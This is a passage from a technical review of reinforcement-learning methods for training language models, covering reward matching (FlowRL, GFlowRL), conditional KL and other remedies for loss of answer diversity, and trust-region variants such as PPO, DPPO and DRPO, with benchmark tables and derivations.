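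The paper sets clip parameters with these names to 0.2 and 0.28. If they are the bounds on the gap, the clip is almost always active. At the default $b=8$, a correct and a wrong response differ by 8 in the reward term, so at least one of their gaps lies outside the range unless the log-ratios offset this difference. The clipped gap then gives little more than the direction of the update. That would explain why $b$ has little effect on average accuracy, which stayed between 37.2% and 38.2% for values of $b$ from 1 to 10 and was 36.4% at 15.

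Removing the clip lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 40.92% to 37.02% and raised its mean gradient norm from 0.095 to 0.601. The norm without the clip was still far below FlowRL's, which supports the view that the learned network was a source of the spikes.

Much of GFlowRL's improvement must come from the division by length, the importance weight and the clip, because the group average alone does not explain it. Liu and colleagues report that training with an earlier loss, which minimises the variance of the implied values of $\log Z$, barely improved the starting model. On the first step after sampling, that loss has the same gradient as squared residuals around a group average.

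### Dense and mixture-of-experts results

GFlowRL had the best average at every size tested. The first two models in the table are dense, so every token passes through all the weights. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Their routing can differ between the generation and training programs, which widens the training-inference mismatch.

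| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.02% | 32.48% | 35.63% | 40.92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.68% | 38.34% | 48.39% | 50.42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.52% | 75.78% | diverged | 78.32% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.29% | 82.40% | diverged | 83.35% |

The GRPO and FlowRL scores for the dense models match those published by Zhu and colleagues. But GFlowRL's training settings include 16 responses per prompt, compared with 8 for FlowRL. Its evaluation settings also have a different sampling temperature and cut-off. These differences may explain some of GFlowRL's five-point lead on the 7-billion-parameter model.

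The more important result in the mixture-of-experts runs is that GFlowRL trained stably where FlowRL diverged. FlowRL also diverged on an adversarial-testing task with a noisier reward. Because computing power was limited, the 235-billion-parameter run reused the smaller model's settings and lasted only 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO. Thirty steps is a short test of stability, and a one-point lead without repeated runs is weak evidence of better accuracy.

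On code, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 1646, about 100 points above FlowRL. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 2048 after 400 steps, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, a GRPO-based recipe that trained for 600 steps.

### Where extra variety could come from

With the reference factor included, reward matching has the same optimum as KL-penalised reward maximisation at the same $\beta$. Both papers present reward matching as an alternative to maximisation that preserves variety, but that contrast holds only against maximisation without a penalty. Zhu and colleagues show that their objective maximises reward, the reference's log-probability and entropy together. The last two terms sum to the negative KL divergence from the reference. Whitammer and colleagues had noted that GFlowNets are equivalent to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning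 when there is only one way to build each object, as with text.

A difference in temperature could still produce more variety, because weaker reward weighting preserves more of the reference model's spread. GFlowRL's shared settings use a KL coefficient of zero, and neither paper compares its method with a KL-penalised baseline at a matched strength. However, FlowRL's results do not favour a softer target. Its average rose from 31.34% at $b=5$ to 35.63% at $b=15$, then fell slightly to 35.09% at $b=30$. The nominal temperature is also misleading because of the division by length, as the exponent of 15,000 shows.

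The estimator and the training path are more plausible sources. On fresh samples, half of FlowRL's update for one response is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(b\,\hat r-\log Z_\phi-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

GRPO, in the form Zhu and colleagues give, uses $\hat r\,\nabla\log\pi/|y|$. Apart from overall scale, it differs from FlowRL only in the last two terms in the bracket. If the policy has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.1 on average, the reference term is 0.1, compared with a reward term of 26 or −8.7. The pull towards the reference is therefore tiny in a run of a few hundred steps. The methods differ more once the policy has moved away from the rollout policy, because GRPO clips each token separately and stops some gradients, while FlowRL reweights the whole response. With either method, sampling noise can also remove rare correct answers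 before the policy reaches the optimum.

The evidence that these methods produce varied solutions comes mainly from language models that rated the variety of 16 solutions to a problem from 1 to 5. In the GFlowRL paper's comparison, PPO scored 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. The ratings covered wrong solutions as well as correct ones, so a model could score well by producing many different wrong solutions.

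LiveCodeBench scores answers for correctness, so it can be used to check whether variety is useful. If it is, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts should rise by more than average accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.75% | 52.32% | 19.57 |
| PPO | 35.10% | 54.48% | 19.38 |
| FlowRL | 37.43% | 56.27% | 18.84 |
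| GFlowRL | 38.62% | 58.06% | 19.44 |

The difference is almost the same for all four methods. FlowRL and GFlowRL solved more problems on this benchmark, but the gain seems to come from higher accuracy per attempt, with no sign of a wider range of correct solutions.

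## Keeping variety among correct answers: conditional KL

With a right-or-wrong reward, the tilted target and exact updates anchored to the rollout policy both preserve the proportions among correct answers. Trained models still lose variety in practice. The usual sign is that single-attempt accuracy rises while pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, falls. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. Its accuracy rose, but its pass@k dropped sharply. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute such losses partly to sampling noise that accumulates over many updates.

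### A target that moves with the policy

Their argument starts from the policy conditioned on success. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ correctly, this distribution is

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(x)},$$

which drops the wrong responses and rescales the correct ones. The ratio $\pi^+/\pi$ equals $1/\rho$ for every correct response, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi)=-\log\rho(x).$$

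Bringing the policy closer to its own correct answers is therefore the same as maximising the logarithm of its success rate. Tajwar and colleagues had reached this objective by another route and called it MaxRL. They expand the logarithm as

$$\log\rho=-\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{(1-\rho)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-\rho)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The MaxRL gradient is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over correct responses, so the basic estimator divides by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. With $N$ samples it is unbiased for the first $N$ terms of the series, which means that extra samples change the objective as well as reducing the noise.

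For a single prompt, MaxRL and ordinary reinforcement learning have gradients in the same direction. They differ in how much weight each prompt gets:

| Success rate | Ordinary reward | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. MaxRL does not set the proportions of the different correct answers to a prompt, so this advantage probably comes from training less on prompts that the model already solves.

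The target $\pi^+$ moves with the policy, so if sampling noise distorts the 2-to-1 ratio of B to C in the running example, nothing restores it. The same is true of a rollout anchor alone.

### How zero-mean noise lowers entropy

To isolate the effect of noise, Huang, Yan and colleagues study a procedure with no preference among responses. The model samples $m$ responses and takes a step that makes each of them more likely, as if every response had earned a reward of 1. Any one batch changes the weights, but the expected change is zero because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero under the policy. The expected change in the probabilities is also approximately zero.

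Entropy can still fall on average. A function that curves downwards loses more from a step in one direction than it gains from an equal step in the other. If entropy is concave in the weights along every update that the sampling might produce, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\pi_{k+1})]\;\le\;H(\pi_k)-\frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu\ge0$ is a lower bound on the downward curvature and $\mathrm{Tr}\,F$ is the average squared length of $\nabla\log\pi$. Doubling the learning rate quadruples this guaranteed loss, and doubling the number of samples halves it. A single step may raise entropy, for instance when the batch happens to contain a rare response.

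The concavity assumption is a serious restriction, because entropy is always concave in the probabilities but not in the weights that produce them. With two responses and one logit each, entropy is concave in the logits only while the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, the same zero-mean noise raises entropy on average. The policy can still spend most of a long run near one response, because the updates shrink there and so it leaves slowly, but the theorem does not prove this. The theorem therefore describes the early loss of entropy better than the later stages.

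Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, avoid the assumption by modelling the noise in the probabilities themselves. In their idealised version of GRPO, the expected update preserves the proportions among correct answers, but mini-batch noise makes those proportions drift randomly, like gene frequencies in a small population, until one answer takes over. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same analogy and finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of responses per prompt.

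The most surprising test by Huang, Yan and colleagues gives every sample a reward of −1. The theorem predicts that entropy will fall overall, even though likely responses receive most of the penalties. Suppose that two responses have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Three times in four, the model samples the likelier one, and the penalty lowers the log-odds in its favour by $0.5\eta$. One time in four, it samples the other, and the penalty raises those log-odds by $1.5\eta$. The average change in log-odds is still zero, but the theorem predicts that the frequent increases in entropy will be small and the rarer falls large enough to outweigh them.

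Huang, Yan and colleagues observed this pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K prompts, using plain stochastic gradient descent and one random seed. So noise can lower a language model's entropy without any reward signal, but the experiment does not show how much noise contributes in GRPO, which gives every response an advantage of zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. In a separate test with real rewards, they used an advantage estimate to reduce the noise, and entropy fell less, although the training rewards ended up similar.

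### Does maximising reward cause the concentration?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that noise is unnecessary. They consider exact gradient ascent on expected reward with one logit per outcome, and show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)}=\pi(i)\,a(i)-\pi(j)\,a(j),$$

where $a$ is the advantage. For two correct outcomes the advantages are both $1-\rho$, and the right-hand side becomes $(1-\rho)\,(\pi(i)-\pi(j))$, so the likelier outcome pulls ahead.

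In the running example, following this gradient exactly makes B about 5 times as likely as C at 90% accuracy and about 14 times as likely at 99%. MaxRL and GRPO would follow the same path for this one prompt, at different speeds. Because the advantage shrinks as accuracy rises, the ratio in this example eventually grows only with the square root of training time, not exponentially as Sinha and colleagues describe.

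This result is consistent with the one that opened the section, which concerns exact KL-limited steps rather than ordinary gradient steps. Whether noise is necessary for a large network to lose variety therefore depends on which kind of step its training more closely resembles.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) provide the clearest test in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, although they did not design it to compare the two accounts. They ran GRPO on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and repeated each run with five seeds.

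| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Final winner in five runs |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | First output 3 times, the others once each |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | First output 5 times |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | First output 5 times |

When the outputs start equal, the exact gradient would keep them tied, so noise must have determined the winner. If noise alone also determined the winner from an unequal start, each output would win with a probability equal to its initial share. The favourite would then have about a 1% chance of winning all five times with the mild skew and 6% with the strong one. It won every time in both cases, which suggests that the gradient systematically amplifies an existing lead in this setting.

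The theorem of Sinha and colleagues applies to a toy policy with one logit per output, whereas a language model shares its weights among all responses. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) offer some evidence in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the mechanism carries over to language models. They compared the gradients of correct MATH-500 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Reinforcing one solution tended to reinforce others that used the same method, but its effect on solutions that used different methods was weak or negative. A method may therefore behave rather like a single output in the toy policy.

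They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always stop a model from concentrating on one strategy. The proof assumes that the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by a large enough margin relative to $\beta$, so it does not cover equally good strategies.

Maze experiments by Tajwar and colleagues also suggest that noise is not the whole cause. The researchers trained a small transformer on a million different mazes, many with several valid routes, using between 4 and 128 samples per maze. More samples should reduce sampling noise, yet the models trained with GRPO solved hardly more mazes when given many attempts than when given one. A direct test would vary the number of samples used to train a large model, keep the expected update fixed, and measure the proportions of the different correct solutions.

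### Conditional KL

Huang, Yan and colleagues propose penalising only the change in those proportions. Conditional KL regularisation (CKL) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}^+),$$

where $\pi_{\rm ref}^+$ is the reference policy conditioned on success. The ordinary KL penalty contains this quantity along with two others:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\underbrace{\rho\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\rm ref}}+(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho_{\rm ref}}}_{\text{change in accuracy}}+\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_{\rm ref}^+)+(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi_{\rm ref}^-).$$

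Here $\pi^-$ is the policy conditioned on failure. The ordinary KL term penalises the policy for becoming more accurate and for changing its mix of wrong answers, while CKL penalises neither.

In the running example, a policy that removes A and keeps B and C at 2 to 1 has an ordinary KL divergence of 1.20 from the reference and a conditional KL divergence of zero. For a policy that always writes B, the ordinary divergence is 1.61 and the conditional divergence is 0.41. The optimal policy under CKL is therefore perfectly accurate and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, whatever the value of $\beta$. Under the ordinary penalty, the optimum approaches this policy only as $\beta$ goes to zero, where the penalty barely corrects a drift from C to B. CKL can correct this drift strongly without giving up reward, whether noise or the gradient caused it.

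The estimator uses the responses that GRPO has already sampled. For each correct response $i$ it computes $d_i=\log\pi(y_i)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i)$ and subtracts the average over the $n$ correct responses in the group:

$$c_i=d_i-\frac1n\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}d_j.$$

The software adds $-\beta c_i$ to the reward signal. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the centred values $c_i$ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the term does not penalise the shared rise of 1.5. Wrong responses get no penalty, and neither does a correct response that is the only correct one in its group.

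On average, this gives the gradient of the conditional KL times $(n-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. The experiments use four samples per prompt, so the factor is 0.75 when all four are correct, 0.25 when two are correct, and zero when only one is. The protection is therefore weakest on hard prompts, where a lost solution is least likely to reappear.

Huang, Yan and colleagues tested CKL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset with GRPO, first for 4 epochs and then for 20. They tracked the entropy of correct responses separately from total entropy. Wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so total entropy drops as accuracy improves, even if correct answers stay just as varied. CKL with $\beta=1$ preserved the entropy of correct responses about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$, and its accuracy was consistently higher.

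They then compared pass@k after 20 epochs on MATH-500 and two harder sets of competition problems, Apex Shortlist and Apex 2025. Training without a penalty gave higher accuracy on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on Apex 2025. CKL did better than ordinary KL across the three sets. These results support CKL over ordinary KL, but they come from one small model and one seed, and they include no comparison with the methods below.

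### Evening out the correct answers

CKL preserves the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers, including any arbitrary differences. Other remedies aim to make correct answers equally likely. Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, divides an outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. The expected gradient becomes $\sum_i r_i\nabla\log\pi(i)$, the same as in ordinary supervised training on a target proportional to reward. This target is uniform over outcomes with equal reward.

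Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, reaches the same target by adding to $\log\rho$ a penalty on the forward KL from the uniform distribution over correct responses to $\pi^+$. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead match the policy to a target within each sampled group,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},$$

by adding a squared-error term to the GRPO loss.

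The table compares the targets for the running example. The last row assumes that each response is one token long, that the group contains one copy of each response, and that the matching term is used alone.

| Method | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL, β = 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 0.253 |
| Conditional KL | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
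| UCPO | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Group matching, α = 1 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 |

Giving correct outcomes equal probability makes most sense when they are few and distinct. A written solution can be padded indefinitely and still be correct, so a uniform distribution over all correct texts would consist mainly of very long ones. Inverse probability scaling avoids this by counting final outcomes, such as molecules or graphs. But when the outcome is the single correct answer to a mathematics problem, the method does not preserve different ways of reaching it.

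Conditional KL works well on tasks with many valid answers. In HypoSpace, a language model has to find all the hypotheses that fit some data, and Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

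The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and sets a floor on the estimate. On causal graphs with groups of eight, a floor of 0.1 never applies, since an outcome seen once has a frequency of 0.125. Recovery was 27.5% with that floor and 42.0% with a floor of 0.2. The milder correction worked better than the one the theory prescribes, probably because it kept rare outcomes from dominating the update.

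UCPO's evidence comes from mathematics. Averaged over five benchmarks, it gave these results:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Coverage improved on all three models, though accuracy fell on the smallest. An entropy-based bonus came within 0.2 points of UCPO's pass@64 on the second model, so the uniform target may not be essential. UCPO does not follow that target closely in practice, because it weights correct responses by the inverse of their whole-sequence probabilities. These can differ enormously between long texts, so nearly all the extra weight may go to the least likely response.

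Group matching handles length differently, by comparing average log-probabilities per token. Two correct responses meet its target when those averages are equal, so if one is twice as long, its total probability is the square of the other's. The path of training is a more likely cause of the loss of variety than reverse KL, because reverse KL is smallest at the target, which includes every correct answer. Li and colleagues instead blame reverse KL, which they say pushes the model toward a single mode.

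On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems such as route planning, group matching achieved an average solution quality of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, group matching achieved 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. These scores measure how close solutions come to the best known ones, so they are only indirect evidence that the model kept a wider range of solutions.

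## Limiting each update: PPO, DPPO and DRPO

Reward matching and conditional KL change the distribution that training aims for. Other methods limit how far the policy can move from the rollout policy before it generates new samples, and the most common is PPO's clip. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use two tokens to illustrate why the importance ratio is a poor thing to clip:

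| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, in a good response | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common, in a bad response | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 |

With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the probability ratio, PPO stops raising the rare token's probability but can keep lowering the common token's, even though the common token's probability has changed 19 times as much in absolute terms.

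### What PPO's clip measures

The gradient of PPO's objective for one token is

$$M_t\,\rho_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } |\rho_t-1|>\varepsilon,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition $A_t(\rho_t-1)>0$ means the token's probability has already moved in the direction the advantage favours. Past the boundary, the objective for that token equals the constant $(1\pm\varepsilon)A_t$, which has no gradient. The mask $M_t$ removes only this token's own contribution to the gradient. All tokens share the same weights, so updates from other tokens can still move its ratio further from 1.

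Total variation is half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over the rollout policy's samples, and PPO in effect tests this average using a single sample. For the rare token, half of $|\rho_t-1|$ is 49.5, although total variation cannot exceed 1. The average over many samples is still correct, but only because the rollout policy picks that token about once in 10,000 draws.

Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens with a rollout probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The training-inference mismatch also makes the ratios of such tokens fluctuate widely before any update.

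### The policy-improvement bound

The theory behind trust regions explains why total variation is the quantity to control. For a response of two tokens, the exact correction for old samples multiplies the reward by $\rho_1\rho_2$, and

$$\rho_1\rho_2-1=(\rho_1-1)+(\rho_2-1)+(\rho_1-1)(\rho_2-1).$$

Token-by-token training keeps the first two terms and drops the product. For $T$ tokens, the part it keeps is

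$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rm old}\Big[r\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big],$$

and the part it drops multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything after it.

Qi and colleagues bound the dropped part as follows. The average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the total variation at token $t$. The corresponding average for the rest of the response is at most twice the sum of the total variations at the remaining $T-t$ tokens. If no next-token distribution moves by more than $D_{\max}$ and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, each token contributes at most $4r_{\max}(T-t)D_{\max}^2$. Adding these up gives

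$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\rm old})\;\ge\;L(\pi)-2\,r_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so one can also replace the sum over the remaining tokens by 1. This gives a second bound, which grows more slowly with length:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\rm old})\;\ge\;L(\pi)-4\,r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rm old}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t\Big].$$

Both bounds use exact averages, but a real batch gives only a noisy estimate of $L$. In the first bound, $D_{\max}$ also covers every partial response that could arise, including those never sampled.

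The bounds are too loose to guarantee that a realistic update improves the expected reward. With 1,000 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1 and a $D_{\max}$ of 0.001, the first penalty is about 2, which is larger than any possible gain. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives much tighter versions. In its example of 4,096 tokens, the error bound falls from 839 to 4.1. But the total variation between the two distributions over whole responses is 0.05, so the expected reward could not change by more than 0.05. The theory is more useful for deciding what a limit should measure than for guaranteeing improvement.

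### DAPO, CISPO and GSPO

Several methods changed the clip before any replaced the ratio. *DAPO* (2025) gives the clip separate lower and upper bounds, usually 0.8 and 1.28. The higher upper bound is meant to let unlikely tokens become more probable faster, but a token with probability 0.0001 can still rise only to 0.000128 in one round, compared with 0.00012 under PPO. The outcome for both tokens in the example is the same as under PPO.

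CISPO never blocks a token. It weights each token's gradient by the importance ratio, which it treats as a constant and caps, for instance at 3. With that cap, the rare token's weight is 3 instead of 100, and the common token's weight stays at 0.808. The cap limits how much a single token can contribute, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving further away.

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and all but one have a ratio of 1. The mean is 1.0046 if the exception is the rare token and 0.9998 if it is the common one. Averaging shrinks the effect of both changes, but the rare token still moves the mean far more.

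Qi and colleagues tested the reasoning behind DAPO's higher upper bound by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with clipping removed only for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper bound for these tokens kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower bound gave the fastest start, but entropy then collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both worked best, so raising the upper bound addresses only part of the problem. In a similar run, the tokens that PPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that help structure an argument, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus".

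### DPPO: a limit on probability moved

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's one-sided mask but replaces $|\rho_t-1|$ with a measure $D_t$ of how far the next-token distribution has moved:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Computing $D_t$ exactly would mean storing both programs' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The binary approximation avoids this by treating all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. If the sampled token's probability falls by 0.19, the alternative's rises by 0.19, and half the sum of the two changes is

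$$D_t^{\rm bin}=|\pi(y_t)-\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)|=\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)\,|\rho_t-1|.$$

The binary version of DPPO is therefore a ratio clip whose width depends on the token:

$$|\rho_t-1|\le\frac{\delta}{\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)}.$$

At $\delta=0.15$, the rare token's ratio can rise to 1,501, while the common token's can fall only to 0.848. DPPO therefore allows the rare token's update and blocks the common one's, the reverse of what PPO does. At $\delta=0.2$, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their large runs, DPPO blocks neither.

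Another version uses KL divergence, usually with a threshold of 0.05. Under the binary approximation, the divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.0095 for the rare token and 0.181 for the common one. Only the common token exceeds the threshold, which is again the reverse of PPO's result.

The top-k approximation tracks the $k$ most likely tokens and the sampled token separately, and merges the rest. Merging tokens can hide shifts of probability between them but cannot create any, so both the binary and top-k approximations give lower bounds on the true divergence. The binary approximation can be well below the true value. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which training changes the probabilities of four tokens from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If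 the first token is the sampled one, the binary measure is 0.03, while the true total variation is 0.11. A top-2 measure gives exactly 0.11.

The cruder approximation seems to be enough. It performed about as well as the top-$k$ approximation with $k=20$ on the 30-billion-parameter model. In a separate run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the top-20 measure was close to exact.

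### Evidence for DPPO

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They trained it on 1,460 MATH problems that it could already solve in some attempts, so a stable method should bring training accuracy close to 100%. DPPO nearly achieved this, but CISPO and a version with neither mask nor cap collapsed as the gap between the training and generation programs grew, even though the learning rate was only about 10⁻⁶.

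Stability also depended on which old probabilities the update was measured against. A clipped method that recomputed them in the training program collapsed, and so did DPPO when Qi and colleagues modified it to do the same. A limit measured from recomputed probabilities lets the numerical mismatch grow unchecked. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training compute.

A further experiment tested which updates cause the instability by starting with no mask and adding the weakest one that would stabilise training. That mask blocked updates only for tokens in below-average responses, and only when the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 did not stabilise training. The updates blocked at 0.5 never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Since blocking them changed the outcome, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, though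 it comes from one small model. It also doesn't show that stability requires a threshold as tight as 0.15 or 0.2, because the common token's fall of 0.19 would not count among the harmful updates here.

The larger experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five set-ups. Three started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. One of these was plain, one used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and one used routing replay, which makes the training program send each token through the same subnetworks as the generation program did. The other two set-ups used the reasoning version of that model and Qwen3-8B-Base.

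In all five, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on the AIME competition problems than GRPO with a raised upper bound. GRPO collapsed on the reasoning model, and CISPO collapsed on the plain 30-billion-parameter base model. On that base model, DPPO without routing replay also beat both baselines with routing replay. Results were similar for total-variation thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20, so the method needs little tuning within that range. Training can still collapse when the limit is tighter, as it did under tighter clipping in a case described in the next section.

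### DRPO: from a mask to a smooth penalty

DPPO's mask switches a token's gradient from full strength to zero at the boundary and does nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues fix both problems with Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). They start from Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which has the same objective as Clipping-Free Policy Optimization. As a function of $\rho_t$, it is an upside-down parabola with its peak at PPO's boundary, $1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one. Replacing the fixed width $\varepsilon$ with DPPO's variable width $\delta/\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)$ gives the DRPO objective:

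$$\rho_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)\,(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to $\rho_t$ is $A_t-|A_t|\,\pi_{\rm old}(\rho_t-1)/\delta$. Since $\pi_{\rm old}(\rho_t-1)=\pi-\pi_{\rm old}$ and $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is $w_t\,\rho_tA_t\nabla\log\pi$ with

$$w_t=1-\mathrm{sign}(A_t)\,\frac{\pi(y_t)-\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$, the rare token's gradient is multiplied by a weight of $1-0.0099/0.2\approx0.95$, and the common token's by $1-0.19/0.2=0.05$.

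Suppose the common token falls further, to 0.70. It is then past the peak of its parabola, so lowering its probability further would reduce the objective. Its weight is −0.45, so training raises its probability again even though the response was bad. If the token were at 0.80 and its advantage were positive, the weight would be 1.95, because the reward and the penalty would both push its probability back up.

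The next table compares the rules. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the unrestricted gradient $\rho_tA_t\nabla\log\pi$.

| Rule | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| DAPO's clip, 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 | 1 |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | 0.03 | 1 |
| SPO, ε = 0.2 | −494 | 0.04 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| DRPO, δ = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

SPO's weight of −494 shows why its penalty is risky with a large vocabulary. Averaged over the rollout policy's samples, and apart from constants, the two penalties are

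$$\text{SPO: }\sum_v|A(v)|\,\frac{(\pi(v)-\pi_{\rm old}(v))^2}{\pi_{\rm old}(v)},\qquad \text{DRPO: }\sum_v|A(v)|\,(\pi(v)-\pi_{\rm old}(v))^2.$$

SPO's penalty is an advantage-weighted chi-squared divergence, which divides by $\pi_{\rm old}$ and so penalises changes to rare tokens heavily. With equal advantages, SPO penalises the rare token's change about 27 times as much as the common token's, while DRPO penalises the common token's change about 370 times as much as the rare one's.

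DRPO's weight always lies between $1-1/\delta$ and $1+1/\delta$, but the advantage is also multiplied by $\rho_t$. The rare token's total multiplier is therefore still about 95, so DRPO does not remove the noise from large ratios. Qi and colleagues capped the ratio at 5 in their large DPPO runs.

### DRPO's experiments

Yao and colleagues compared DRPO with GRPO, SPO, DPPO and the unrestricted objective in six settings. Three used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, once at the usual 16-bit precision, once with 8-bit numbers for generation, and once with 8-bit numbers throughout. The other three used Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the stability test. DRPO matched or beat the best other method on AIME in all six settings.

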